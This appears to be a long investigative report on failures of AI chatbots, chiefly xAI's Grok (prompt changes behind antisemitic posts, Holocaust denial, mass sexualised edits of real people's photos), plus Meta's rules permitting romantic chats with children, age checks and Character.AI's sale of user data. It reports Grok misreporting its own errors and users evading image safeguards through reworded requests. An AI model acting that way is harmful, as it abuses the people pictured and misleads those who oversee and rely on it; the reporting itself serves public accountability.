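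Tay learned from the people who talked to it, so hostile users could change how it answered everyone else. According to xAI, users' posts influenced Grok's replies within a thread, and the company's own instructions made Grok go along with them. A fault in the instructions is easier to fix, because deleting an instruction requires no retraining. Engineers can also test the explanation by running the same threads with and without the suspect instructions. The provider has less of an excuse for this kind of fault, since it wrote the instructions.

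One user's conversation with Grok can affect another's because Grok searches X and the web. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it found a viral meme about "MechaHitler", which stemmed from Grok's own outputs in July, and used it in new answers. Willison records that xAI then changed the prompt again to tell Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

### The May failure and the published prompts

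Outsiders could read some of Grok's instructions in July because of a failure two months earlier. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about a plot to wipe out white people, in unrelated conversations, including one in which a user had asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary. 404 Media's *Why did Grok start talking about white genocide* described such replies appearing all afternoon and reported that xAI gave no explanation when asked.

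xAI gave one the next day. Someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 am on 14 May and had got round the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The explanation resembled one from February, when users found an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, told users that an employee had added it without asking anyone, as Fortune (2025) reported.

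In May, Grok also posted that it was sceptical of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. A later Grok post attributed this to a programming error and an unauthorised change. That explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model cannot inspect itself to find out why it gave an answer.

xAI made three promises after the "white genocide" replies, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk’s xAI tries to explain Grok’s South African race relations freakout* reproduces. It would publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24/7 team to deal with bad answers that automated systems had missed.

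Publishing Grok's prompt proved useful in July. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* that Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI had read the new prompt and connected it with a change in Grok's political answers. The article appeared more than seven hours before xAI stopped the bot. Although it concerned political bias rather than antisemitism, it shows how quickly an outsider can trace a change in behaviour to a published instruction.

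Published prompts also make experiments possible. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under the different prompts that xAI had used over time. By 11 July, the changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion, and a version for businesses, which did not have these instructions, gave much more neutral answers. The experiment is good evidence that a few lines in a prompt can change Grok's political slant, but not that they can make it praise Hitler.

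If xAI's explanation is right, the published prompts also led outsiders to the wrong cause. Willison first blamed the "politically incorrect" line, and xAI itself deleted that line on Tuesday evening. xAI later blamed a different instruction, about offending people who are politically correct, but Willison found that it had never appeared in the published prompts. The instruction may have dated from before xAI began publishing them, but nobody reading the public files could have known that the bot was using it.

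Willison pointed out that xAI updated the files by hand and urged it to publish each new prompt automatically. That would not have revealed the extra instructions in July, because other software added them. A complete record would have to include everything the model receives apart from users' own material.

On 15 July, xAI restored the instruction that permitted Grok to make politically incorrect claims, barely a week after removing it. This is consistent with xAI's view that the instruction had not caused the posts, but several outsiders still suspected that it had.

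### Holocaust denial in November

On 17 November 2025, Grok answered questions in a thread under a post by a convicted French Holocaust denier. Writing in French, it falsely claimed that the plans of a crematorium at Auschwitz showed facilities for disinfecting against typhus with Zyklon B, a cyanide-based pesticide, and that the cyanide traces in the gas chambers were inconsistent with repeated killings.

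In *Elon Musk's Grok goes viral for reviving a long-debunked claim about Auschwitz*, Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025) set out the evidence against this claim. The SS used Zyklon B, a pesticide, both to disinfect clothing and to murder people. Building plans show gas chambers with openings for the pesticide and lifts for moving corpses. A July 1943 SS inventory of all the camp's disinfection rooms does not include the gas chambers.

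The Auschwitz museum drew attention to the reply on X. More than a million people had seen it by Wednesday, according to The Times of Israel's *French authorities probing Grok AI over ‘Holocaust-denying comments’*, and Paris prosecutors added it to an existing investigation of X. In a German-language reply on Tuesday, Grok wrote that the claim was false, that it resulted from a "glitch" and unfiltered training data, and that the post had been deleted immediately. Elsewhere it wrote that it had never made the claim. The Associated Press reported that X added no clarification of its own and that xAI did not immediately respond to questions. When the agency tested Grok that Friday, its answers about Auschwitz appeared accurate.

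Grok was replying under an extremist's post, as it might have been in July, but that doesn't prove it was copying the post's tone. Denialist material in its training data or search results could have produced the same answer. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct without seeing the instructions and search results behind the reply.

| | May 2025 | July 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
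| Cause given by the company | Unauthorised prompt change | Update that revived old instructions | None in the first days |
| Time to detection | Reporters noticed the same day | xAI noticed by the next morning and stopped the bot after 16 hours | Unclear; Grok's correction came the next day |
| Who raised the alarm | Users and reporters | X users and the Anti-Defamation League; xAI says it also noticed | The Auschwitz museum |
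| Remedy promised | Published prompts, stricter review, 24/7 monitoring | More tests before release, better monitoring tools, a newly published prompt | None in the first days |

### What became of the promises

xAI did publish its prompts for a time. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited it in November 2025 with regularly releasing the full text for several Grok products, including the bot on X. It found no such openness at Google DeepMind or Meta.

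The company later seems to have stopped updating the prompts it published. In September 2026, its page on the code-sharing site GitHub, under the name SpaceXAI, gave 18 November 2025 as the date of the last update, although the company had since released Grok 4.5 and 4.6. Unless those models ran on instructions nearly ten months old, the public files no longer described the product. The last update came a day after both the Auschwitz post and the launch of Grok 4.1, so it may have had nothing to do with the post.

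The promised stricter review of prompt edits would not have caught July's fault, which came from a software update. xAI says it tests changes to @Grok before release, including by deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour. In this case, either xAI skipped those tests or they did not reveal the problem. xAI later tested the repaired system on simulations of the threads that had gone wrong, which is a sensible check against the same fault returning.

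It is unclear whether xAI set up the 24/7 team. xAI's July statement mentions monitoring by "technical staff" and user feedback, but no round-the-clock team. The overnight delay proves little, since there may have been few hateful replies in the first hours. The delay on Tuesday is harder to excuse, because by then xAI knew about the replies. A monitoring team needs the authority to stop the bot while others look for the cause, and either nobody on duty had that authority or nobody used it in time.

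Former employees have since said that xAI gave safety little attention. One told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", according to The Decoder's *xAI’s founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Devin Kim, a former engineer, is suing xAI in California. He alleges that it fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). These allegations come from people who are in dispute with the company or speaking anonymously, but Kim's lawsuit could bring out internal records showing who monitored Grok and what they were allowed to do.

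## How did Grok come to produce sexual images of real people, and did the restrictions work?

Users were getting Grok to undress women in photographs by May 2025, but the abuse reached a mass scale only in late December, when xAI let users edit any picture on X with one click. The restrictions of January 2026 stopped most of the sexual images in the @Grok account's public replies. They had much less effect on the app and the website, which still produced similar images when journalists tested them. xAI's reasons for releasing these tools with such weak safeguards are less certain, because much of the evidence comes from anonymous employees and from states that are suing the company.

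### From the first reports to the surge

404 Media reported in early May 2025 that people were asking @Grok to remove women's clothes in photographs, and that it replied in public with pictures of the women in bikinis or lingerie. The misuse was therefore publicly known almost eight months before the surge. During those months, xAI added Grok Imagine and the "Edit Image" button.

Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI* dates the launch of the editing feature to 29 December. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that from about that time, users swamped the @Grok account with requests to undress women and children in real photographs or put them in sexual poses. The images soon numbered in the millions, according to their estimate and a separate one in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with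 sexualized images of women and children* (2026). Some users had Grok add blood and bruises to women's bodies. By 7 January, others were having it dress women in bikinis with swastikas, according to Futurism's dated log of the scandal.

Fatimah (2026) reported on 3 January, in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, that Grok had responded to mounting complaints by posting that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". heise online's *X fails to intervene* found that the account could still make sexualized images at midday that Saturday, a day after the post. Chan (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* that governments around the world were complaining by 6 January. The first restriction came on 9 January.

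### Why the abuse spread so fast on X

Apps that undress people in photographs have been in the main app stores since 2023. To use one, a person has to find the app, save a photograph of the victim and upload it. The resulting image stays on the user's phone until they send it to someone.

X removed nearly all of those steps. According to JURIST's *EU launches probe into sexual deepfakes on X*, a user could type an instruction under any photograph on the site and have Grok produce a realistic altered version. The instruction could be a single line, and the user didn't need a copy of the picture. If the user sent the request to the @Grok account, the result appeared in the thread without anyone deciding to share it.

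Posting the images publicly also drew in more users, because everyone who read the thread could see that the request had worked and how to word it. This probably explains much of the speed of the surge, since the account had been capable of similar edits for months. Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) cites industry watchdogs who said that Grok had brought a form of abuse from the darker corners of the internet onto a mainstream platform.

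The surge should have been easy to detect because the requests and results were both public. xAI could have counted them hour by hour without reading any private conversations.

The people in the photographs had no way to opt out. In January, 35 state attorneys general asked xAI to let every X user control whether Grok could edit their content, according to the DC Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*. Such a setting would have protected people against edits made directly from their posts, however the request was worded, but a user could still have saved a photograph and uploaded it to the app.

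### What each restriction covered

On 9 January the @Grok account stopped making pictures for users without a paid subscription and sent them a link to buy one. NBC News reviewed the account's replies that morning and found that sexual images of identifiable people had largely disappeared. But the Grok tab inside X and the standalone app still put people into swimwear and underwear without their consent, and neither required payment. The "Edit Image" button still worked for everyone. According to Futurism's log, the website was producing far more graphic material for free, including sexual images of what appeared to be children.

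Subscribers could still make requests to the public account, so the paywall doesn't fully explain the drop NBC News saw. Either few subscribers were asking for such images, or xAI had also tightened a filter without announcing it.

Peters reproduced X's 14 January announcement in *X claims it has stopped Grok from undressing people*. X said that the @Grok account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing "such as bikinis" for any user, and that only subscribers could create or edit images through the account. It also announced a geoblock, under which neither the account nor the Grok tab would make images of real people in bikinis or underwear for users in countries where such images are illegal. DW reported that X did not name the countries. Gizmodo found the announcement confusing because the rules for the account differed from those for the tab.

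None of these measures applied to the standalone app or website. By 19 March xAI had limited Grok Imagine on both to paying subscribers.

| Date | Restriction | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January 2026 | @Grok makes pictures only for subscribers | Requests by subscribers; free use of the "Edit Image" button, the Grok tab, the app and the website |
| 14 January | @Grok stops editing real people into revealing clothing, for all users | The Grok tab, the app and the website |
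| 14 January | Geoblock on such images from @Grok and the Grok tab where they are illegal | Every other country; the app and the website everywhere |
| By 19 March | Grok Imagine on the app and website only for subscribers | Whatever subscribers could already make |

Two of the four restrictions therefore limited who could make pictures but not what the pictures could show. X argued that a paywall helps to hold abusers accountable. That is partly true, because police can use a card payment to identify an abuser, but by then the image exists. Virginia, which sued Musk's companies in November, claimed that charging users "simply made that generation profitable", according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026).

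The content rule of 14 January was also narrow. It covered revealing clothing but not the sexual poses and injuries that users had also requested. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) mentions a separate lawsuit by Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of the website MuslimGirl, who alleges that Grok made sexualised images of her, including some that removed her hijab. A filter that detects swimwear would not flag a missing headscarf.

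### What later tests found

Reporters at The Verge tested the Grok app on the evening of the announcement. Peters wrote that they could still use a free account to make revealing pictures of a person in a bikini.

On 26 January, CBS News reported in *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* that Grok had altered a picture of a consenting reporter to show the reporter in a transparent bikini. Both the free app and the tool inside X for verified users did this. CBS tested them on a device in Britain and also used a VPN, which disguises a user's location, to make requests appear to come from Belgium and the United States.

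The result from the tool inside X is more damaging, because the geoblock was supposed to cover that tool. Either the block failed, or X had decided that such pictures were legal in all three places. Grok told CBS that it did not know who was in the photograph or whether that person had consented, and that it treated the job as "fictional/fun image editing". Whatever the real reason, Grok made the picture without establishing consent, and would have done the same for an actual abuser.

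The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes the most informative test, run by Reuters. Six men and three women in Britain and the United States gave Grok photographs of themselves and each other, fully clothed. They asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, using invented stories in which the person pictured had not consented. They did not ask for full nudity or sex acts, and Grok produced neither.

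In the first round, from 14 to 16 January, Grok made the images in 45 of 55 attempts (82%). In 31 of those 45 cases, Reuters reporters had warned it that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had told it that the images would be used to degrade the person. In the second round, on 27 and 28 January, Grok made the images in 29 of 43 attempts (67%). Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything. The drop is weak evidence of improvement, because a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten if the true rate had stayed the same.

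Across the two rounds, Grok failed to produce the requested images in 24 attempts, but it described the request as inappropriate in only seven of them. In other cases it gave no answer, returned a generic error or showed different people who appeared to be AI-generated. Counting every missing picture as a refusal would have made the safeguards look better than they were.

A later check found that the restrictions also protected men less well than women. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reported that the new measures stopped the more obvious methods but creative wording still got around them. A rule about "real people" should protect men and women equally, so the difference suggests that xAI aimed its fixes at the images that caused the outcry.

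By mid-April, NBC News had found dozens of AI-generated sexual images of real women posted to X over the previous month. That is far fewer than the thousands an hour seen in January, but reporters searching by hand will miss many.

WIRED's investigation in June found that Grok's own website was hosting dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and at least one politician, the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) and InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). Some were stylised and others looked like photographs. Guides to getting around the restrictions circulated openly. After WIRED asked about the material, some of it became unavailable, and X removed some posts for breaking its rules. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes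 of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that xAI had removed the links WIRED found.

The removals show that xAI could act on this material once somebody pointed it out. They also suggest that nobody at xAI was looking for it, even though it was on the company's own website and the women were famous enough for an automated check to identify many of them.

Reuters measured how often Grok complied, whereas NBC News and WIRED collected examples. Those later examples prove that images were still getting through, but not whether the rate had fallen since January. InternetUA reports that in June, Canada's privacy regulator had yet to see evidence that the new restrictions were effective. More recent accusations come from lawsuits, including one in which Virginia alleges that users openly traded ways around Grok's limits and that Musk's companies did not promptly block them.

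### How rival chatbots handled the same requests

The Reuters reporters also gave identical or nearly identical requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three declined to make any images and typically warned against non-consensual content. In June, InternetUA also reported that ChatGPT blocked such requests immediately.

Even if the reporters had put all 98 requests to each rival and every one had been refused, the true failure rate could still be about 3%. The invented stories also made the requests easier to refuse, because they included the detail that the person had not agreed. A request that does not mention consent would be a harder test. But Grok had the same information and complied in roughly three-quarters of its attempts, and the difference between it and the rivals is far too large to be due to chance.

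The rivals' results matter for blame because they show that a consumer product could refuse these requests in January 2026. xAI's public @Grok account is further evidence, since most such images disappeared from its replies once the company decided it should stop making them. xAI could presumably have applied similar checks to the app at the same time.

### Staffing and warnings

xAI's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens in similar roles, according to The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. Herald Business reported a team of about six in late 2025, which has since shrunk. Both figures can be right if xAI hired a few people towards the end of the year. Vergnolle sets the smaller one against an estimated 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of 2025.

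These numbers show little about who was working on image filters, because the team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. X had its own safety staff, though fewer than before. The Verge, citing Australia's online safety regulator, reports that X lost 30% of its trust and safety staff worldwide and 80% of its safety engineers after Musk bought the company in 2022.

The reported warnings are better evidence than the headcount. Two people told The Washington Post that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers, in meetings and messages, that the company's AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. New Mexico, which sued on 1 December 2026, alleges repeated warnings from employees, testers and users, although Bot Mutiny notes that the state's press release gives no dates for them. According to Vergnolle, X's yearly risk reports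 under EU law never mentioned Grok, and one of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. If the accounts of the warnings are accurate, Musk's companies had enough staff to discover the problem but lacked managers who would delay a feature because of it.

### Spicy mode and the commercial motive

xAI advertised Grok from the start as a chatbot that would answer "spicy" questions that others rejected. Grok Imagine later gained a "spicy" mode for sexual content, and Musk has said that Grok may show nudity of the kind allowed in R-rated films, according to InternetUA.

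Sexual pictures of invented adults are legal in many countries, and a company can offer them without undressing anybody real. But a company that does so gives up the simplest safeguard, which is to refuse all nudity. Besides recognising nudity, its service must also recognise real people and minors and refuse to sexualise them. Virginia similarly argues that most major developers avoided non-consensual images by designing their products not to make sexualised images at all.

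Spicy mode better explains the explicit material on the website than the bikini pictures on X. A ban on nudity alone would not have stopped most of the bikini pictures. To stop them, xAI needed a rule against sexualising photographs of real people, which its rivals evidently enforced.

Virginia also points to Grok's published system prompts. According to Rankin, the state says the prompts told the model to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a person was underage. Such instructions may reduce wrong refusals in fiction or ordinary conversation, but in a tool that edits strangers' photographs, they give the user the benefit of the doubt even though the person pictured may be harmed and isn't there to object. Nobody outside the company can say how much the instructions affected the images.

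Virginia's central accusation is that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature", meant to win users for a product that lagged behind its rivals. Some evidence supports this. Two employees said that Musk had been pushing to make Grok more popular since leaving his government post in May 2025, according to heise online's *Media report*. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that Musk praised the growth in X's users while the images were spreading. On 2 January, Musk posted laughing emojis at a Grok-made picture of a toaster in a bikini, which suggests that he knew about the trend a week before the first restriction.

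Herald Business reports that a heavy reliance on adult content led some staff to leave. Engineers were reportedly disturbed that Grok was making pornography from real people's photographs.

The lawsuits add less to this evidence than one might expect from their number. As Rankin points out, Virginia and Oregon rely heavily on news investigations, so a claim that appears in both a newspaper and a complaint may have a single origin. Vergnolle's conclusion that the guardrails "were removed, or never built" in pursuit of speed, edginess and market value also rests partly on press reports and court claims. The public record supports the view that xAI knew of the danger and released the features anyway, but it does not establish that anyone at the company wanted sexual images of people who had not agreed to them. Internal messages about the December launch could show whether anyone did, if the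 courts order the companies to produce them.

### xAI's defence

For months xAI answered journalists' questions with an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies". Musk blamed "user requests" and occasional "adversarial hacking" of prompts, and said in January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. In July 2026 the company sued a user whom it accused of turning ordinary photographs into child sexual abuse material (Maruf, *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*). The case may deter others, but it requires xAI to argue that its own product made the images.

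xAI also relies on its terms of service. It cited them when it challenged a Minnesota law against nudification, arguing that they already prohibit child sexual abuse material and pornographic depictions of a person's likeness, according to News From The States. Reuters' results show how little such a prohibition achieves if the software does not enforce it.

After Virginia and Oregon sued in November, the company, by then called SpaceXSI, gave a fuller answer. It called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said that explicit images of real people made without their consent had no place on X or in Grok. It said that those responsible had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" and that it had "acted promptly" to tighten Grok Imagine's protections, which were designed to block explicit images of minors or real people.

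The Reuters reporters did not circumvent the filters, though some users certainly looked for ways to do so. The reporters stated openly that the person had not consented, and Grok usually complied. SpaceXSI's claim about explicit images could still be true of that test, because the reporters did not ask for nudity, but it is harder to reconcile with the graphic material on Grok's website in January. The word "promptly" also doesn't fit the dates well. The first restriction came 11 days after the editing feature launched and eight months after 404 Media's report, and the app remained free to use for about two months after that.

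SpaceXSI added that it notifies law enforcement when people try to break its safeguards. It sends reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but Harrison Dupré writes that, according to the centre, more than 90% of xAI's reports about AI-generated material were useless because they lacked key information.

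## How do providers keep sexual conversation away from minors?

In most countries an adult may lawfully ask a chatbot for an erotic story or a flirtatious role-play, which usually depicts nobody real, but the same text can harm a 13-year-old. A classifier that reads only the text can't separate the two cases, so the provider has to know roughly how old the user is. It also needs sound rules about what its chatbot may write to a child. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children.

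### What Meta's guidelines allowed

Meta's rules were in a 200-page internal document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". According to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*, the document defined acceptable outputs for the people building and training Meta AI and the chatbots in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, though it added that acceptable outputs were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". It forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable but still permitted a great deal, especially with teenagers.

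A document like this matters more than an ordinary policy because staff use it to judge a model's answers. If reviewers had checked Meta's chatbots against it, they would have marked romantic replies to children as correct.

Computing's *Meta’s AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors* reported that Meta confirmed the document was genuine and withdrew the passages after Reuters asked about them. Meta called the passages an error, but a letter to the company from Senator Markey's office casts doubt on this, because legal, policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had reportedly approved the document. On 15 August, Hawley (2025), a Republican senator, demanded that Meta preserve its records and hand over documents to Congress.

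Later that month Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers, and in October it announced parental controls. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities, until a new version was ready. Teenagers could still use the general assistant.

New Mexico, which was already suing Meta over child safety, filed internal Meta documents in court that same month. According to Reuters, the documents indicated that Mark Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to companion chatbots despite warnings from safety staff. Meta accused the state of choosing documents selectively. If the state's reading is right, Meta went ahead despite internal warnings, as Musk's companies reportedly did with Grok.

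### Four ways to establish age

The simplest method is to ask for a date of birth, but a child can easily enter a false one. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found in 2024 that 22% of social media users aged 8 to 17 claimed to be adults.

Age prediction uses a model to estimate a user's age from behaviour. OpenAI began using it widely in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals that include the user's stated age, the age of the account, the hours of activity and patterns of use. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a user discusses. The model's estimate can override a stated date of birth and can change later.

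Estimating age from a face requires a live selfie. In 2024 NIST tested six age-estimation programs and found an average error of about three years on visa photographs, which makes it hard to tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. A service can require an estimated age of at least, say, 21 or 25 before treating someone as an adult, but then many young adults will have to prove their age another way.

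Age verification usually requires an identity document. The company doing the check reads the date of birth and compares the photograph with a selfie, which makes it harder for a child to use a parent's card. This provides the strongest evidence of age of the four methods, but it excludes adults who have no accepted document and collects the most sensitive data from everyone else.

OpenAI predicts the age of most users and offers an age check by an outside company, Persona, to adults it has wrongly treated as minors. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a selfie, an identity document or both.

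### What each mistake costs

OpenAI's system misclassified minors as adults in roughly 12% of cases, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. The article puts the number of underage users at 100 million a week, so if the rate applied to all of them, ChatGPT would treat about 12 million minors as adults. The 12% figure dates from March 2026 or earlier, and the system may have improved since.

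Age-detection systems also misclassify some adults as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults stuck in the teenage version, though such complaints don't show how common the error is.

An age predictor can miss minors or wrongly flag adults, and reducing one error usually increases the other. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, of whom 100 are minors. A predictor that misses 12% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults will put 88 minors and 45 adults in the teenage version. If flagging accounts on weaker evidence reduced the missed minors from 12 to 4 but raised the share of adults flagged to 15%, the teenage version would contain 96 minors and 135 adults. OpenAI says it defaults to the safer version when it is unsure.

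Appeals correct only one of the two errors in classifying users by age. An adult wrongly given the minors' version loses access to lawful material but can recover it by proving their age, whereas a 15-year-old mistaken for an adult has no reason to complain. The harm to that child depends on what the adult version offers. If it refuses erotica to everyone, the child is exposed to much less.

Keeping minors away from sexual conversation was one of the difficulties with OpenAI's plan for an "adult mode". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman announced the feature in October 2025, and the company delayed it twice before shelving it in March 2026. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's advisers on well-being had unanimously opposed it. AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reported that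 the company wanted long-term research on sexual conversation and emotional attachment before deciding. In September the feature still had no launch date, and ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotica, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

### Does the teenage version behave differently?

Correctly identifying teenagers is useful only if their version of the chatbot is safer. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its published rules for model behaviour (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). It launched a separate version for teenagers in August 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the chatbot should avoid romantic language as well as sexual role-play, and should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. These rules are nearly the opposite of Meta's old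 guidelines. They also address conversations that start affectionately and turn sexual over many messages, which a filter for explicit words would detect late.

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates products for families, tested the new version and judged it an "unacceptable risk". Robbie Torney, who directs its AI programmes, said the new version did not act very differently from the previous ChatGPT in alerting parents to danger, avoiding the role of a friend or helping with homework (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). The complaint about friendship is relevant here because OpenAI's rule against emotional dependence is meant to stop such relationships from forming, but none of these complaints shows that the chatbot engages in sexual role-play.

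Parents are only a partial safeguard. According to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, they receive no alerts unless they create an account and link it to their child's. A teenager whose parents haven't done this still gets the restricted version.

### Character.AI's age limit and bankruptcy

Character.AI, founded in 2021 by former Google researchers, let users create characters and talk to them, often in romantic role-play. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued the company, alleging that its chatbot had abused him sexually and emotionally. Other families also sued, and the company settled their cases in 2026. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) concluded that nobody under 18 should use Character.AI or similar services, including Nomi and Replika.

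In late 2025 the company stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. It first limited these chats to two hours a day, then ended them on 25 November. Under-18s could still use other features, such as making videos. To enforce the restrictions, the company used its own age model and checks by Persona. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) reports that the company called these steps more conservative than those of its peers.

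That is a stronger safeguard than a version for teenagers, because a minor the company identifies cannot talk a character into breaking its rules. It still fails for every minor the age model misses, and it left the old conversations on the company's servers.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The age limit may have reduced its users and revenue, but Harrison Dupré's December report in Futurism (2026) points to legal fees and to running costs that its income did not cover.

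Character.AI then put its service and users' data up for sale. State attorneys general said the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it. A judge made the company reveal that the investment firm Octave Advisors was behind the bidder. The opening $10 million deal put no privacy limits on the buyer (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). Forty-one states and the District of Columbia objected.

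Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a bid of more than $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of the bid is cash. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), says that the buyer will not receive under-18s' accounts or associated data. The court must still approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

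The exclusion is a real concession to the states, but it depends on the company knowing which users are minors. If the 2.1 million accounts are those Character.AI identified as minors', and its system missed 12% of minors, as OpenAI's did, the buyer would receive nearly 290,000 minors' accounts labelled as adults'.

The sale also includes the AI models. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argues that the court should first establish how the company built them, because they may derive from data it had no right to collect. If Character.AI trained its models on children's conversations, withholding the accounts from the sale will not remove what the models learned from those conversations.

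### What regulators require

Four measures deal directly with companion chatbots and young users. Only the Italian one is a penalty for past conduct.

| Measure | What it requires or found | How it works in practice |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission orders, September 2025 | Seven companies must explain how they test companion chatbots, restrict children's use and earn money from engagement | An inquiry, which accuses no company of breaking the law |
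| California's SB 243, in effect from January 2026 | Notices that the chatbot is AI, a protocol for suicidal users, and extra protection for known minors | Injured people can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| Australia's industry codes, in effect for AI companions from March 2026 | Age checks that keep children from sexually explicit material | The regulator can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million |
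| Italy's decision on Replika, April 2025 | The company had no adequate age check or valid legal basis for using people's data | A fine of €5 million |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent its orders to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It used its power to study industries, so the companies had to answer but did not have to change their products. The answers could still lead to enforcement, since a company that advertises a service as safe for teenagers may be deceiving parents if its own tests show otherwise.

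SB 243 has a narrow rule on sexual content. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit pictures or telling the minor directly to engage in sexual conduct. A romantic role-play in text may do neither. Limiting the rule to known minors also weakens it, because a company that never estimates age can more easily say that it did not know. Every three hours, the operator must remind known minors that they are talking to AI and that they should take a break. Annual reports to the state concern suicide prevention and do not start until July 2027.

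Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill on the day he signed SB 243. The vetoed bill would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms, including sexual conversation. Newsom feared that it would amount to a ban for minors.

Australia's codes require providers to check users' ages if their service presents a risk of sexually explicit conversation, and a typed date of birth is not enough. In October 2025, before the codes took effect, the country's eSafety Commissioner used separate powers to order Character.AI and the companies behind Nomi, Chai and Chub AI to explain how they protected children.

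Italy's case against Replika is the clearest example of enforcement. In February 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered the app's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data after finding that the app had no age check, even though its terms excluded children. The authority later fined Luka for breaking European data protection law, and did not need to prove that a particular sexual message had injured a particular child. This makes data protection law a practical route for regulators. But the fine came more than two years after the order, which is a long time for a child using a service with no age check.

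### Privacy and adults' freedom

Age checks collect data from everyone to protect some users. An adult who objects to OpenAI's analysis of their behaviour can stop it only by verifying their age, where that option is available. OpenAI says that it never receives the selfie or document, and that Persona deletes them within seven days. This reduces the danger, but users still depend on Persona's security. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed identity photographs from about 70,000 users. The contractor had used the photographs to review appeals about age.

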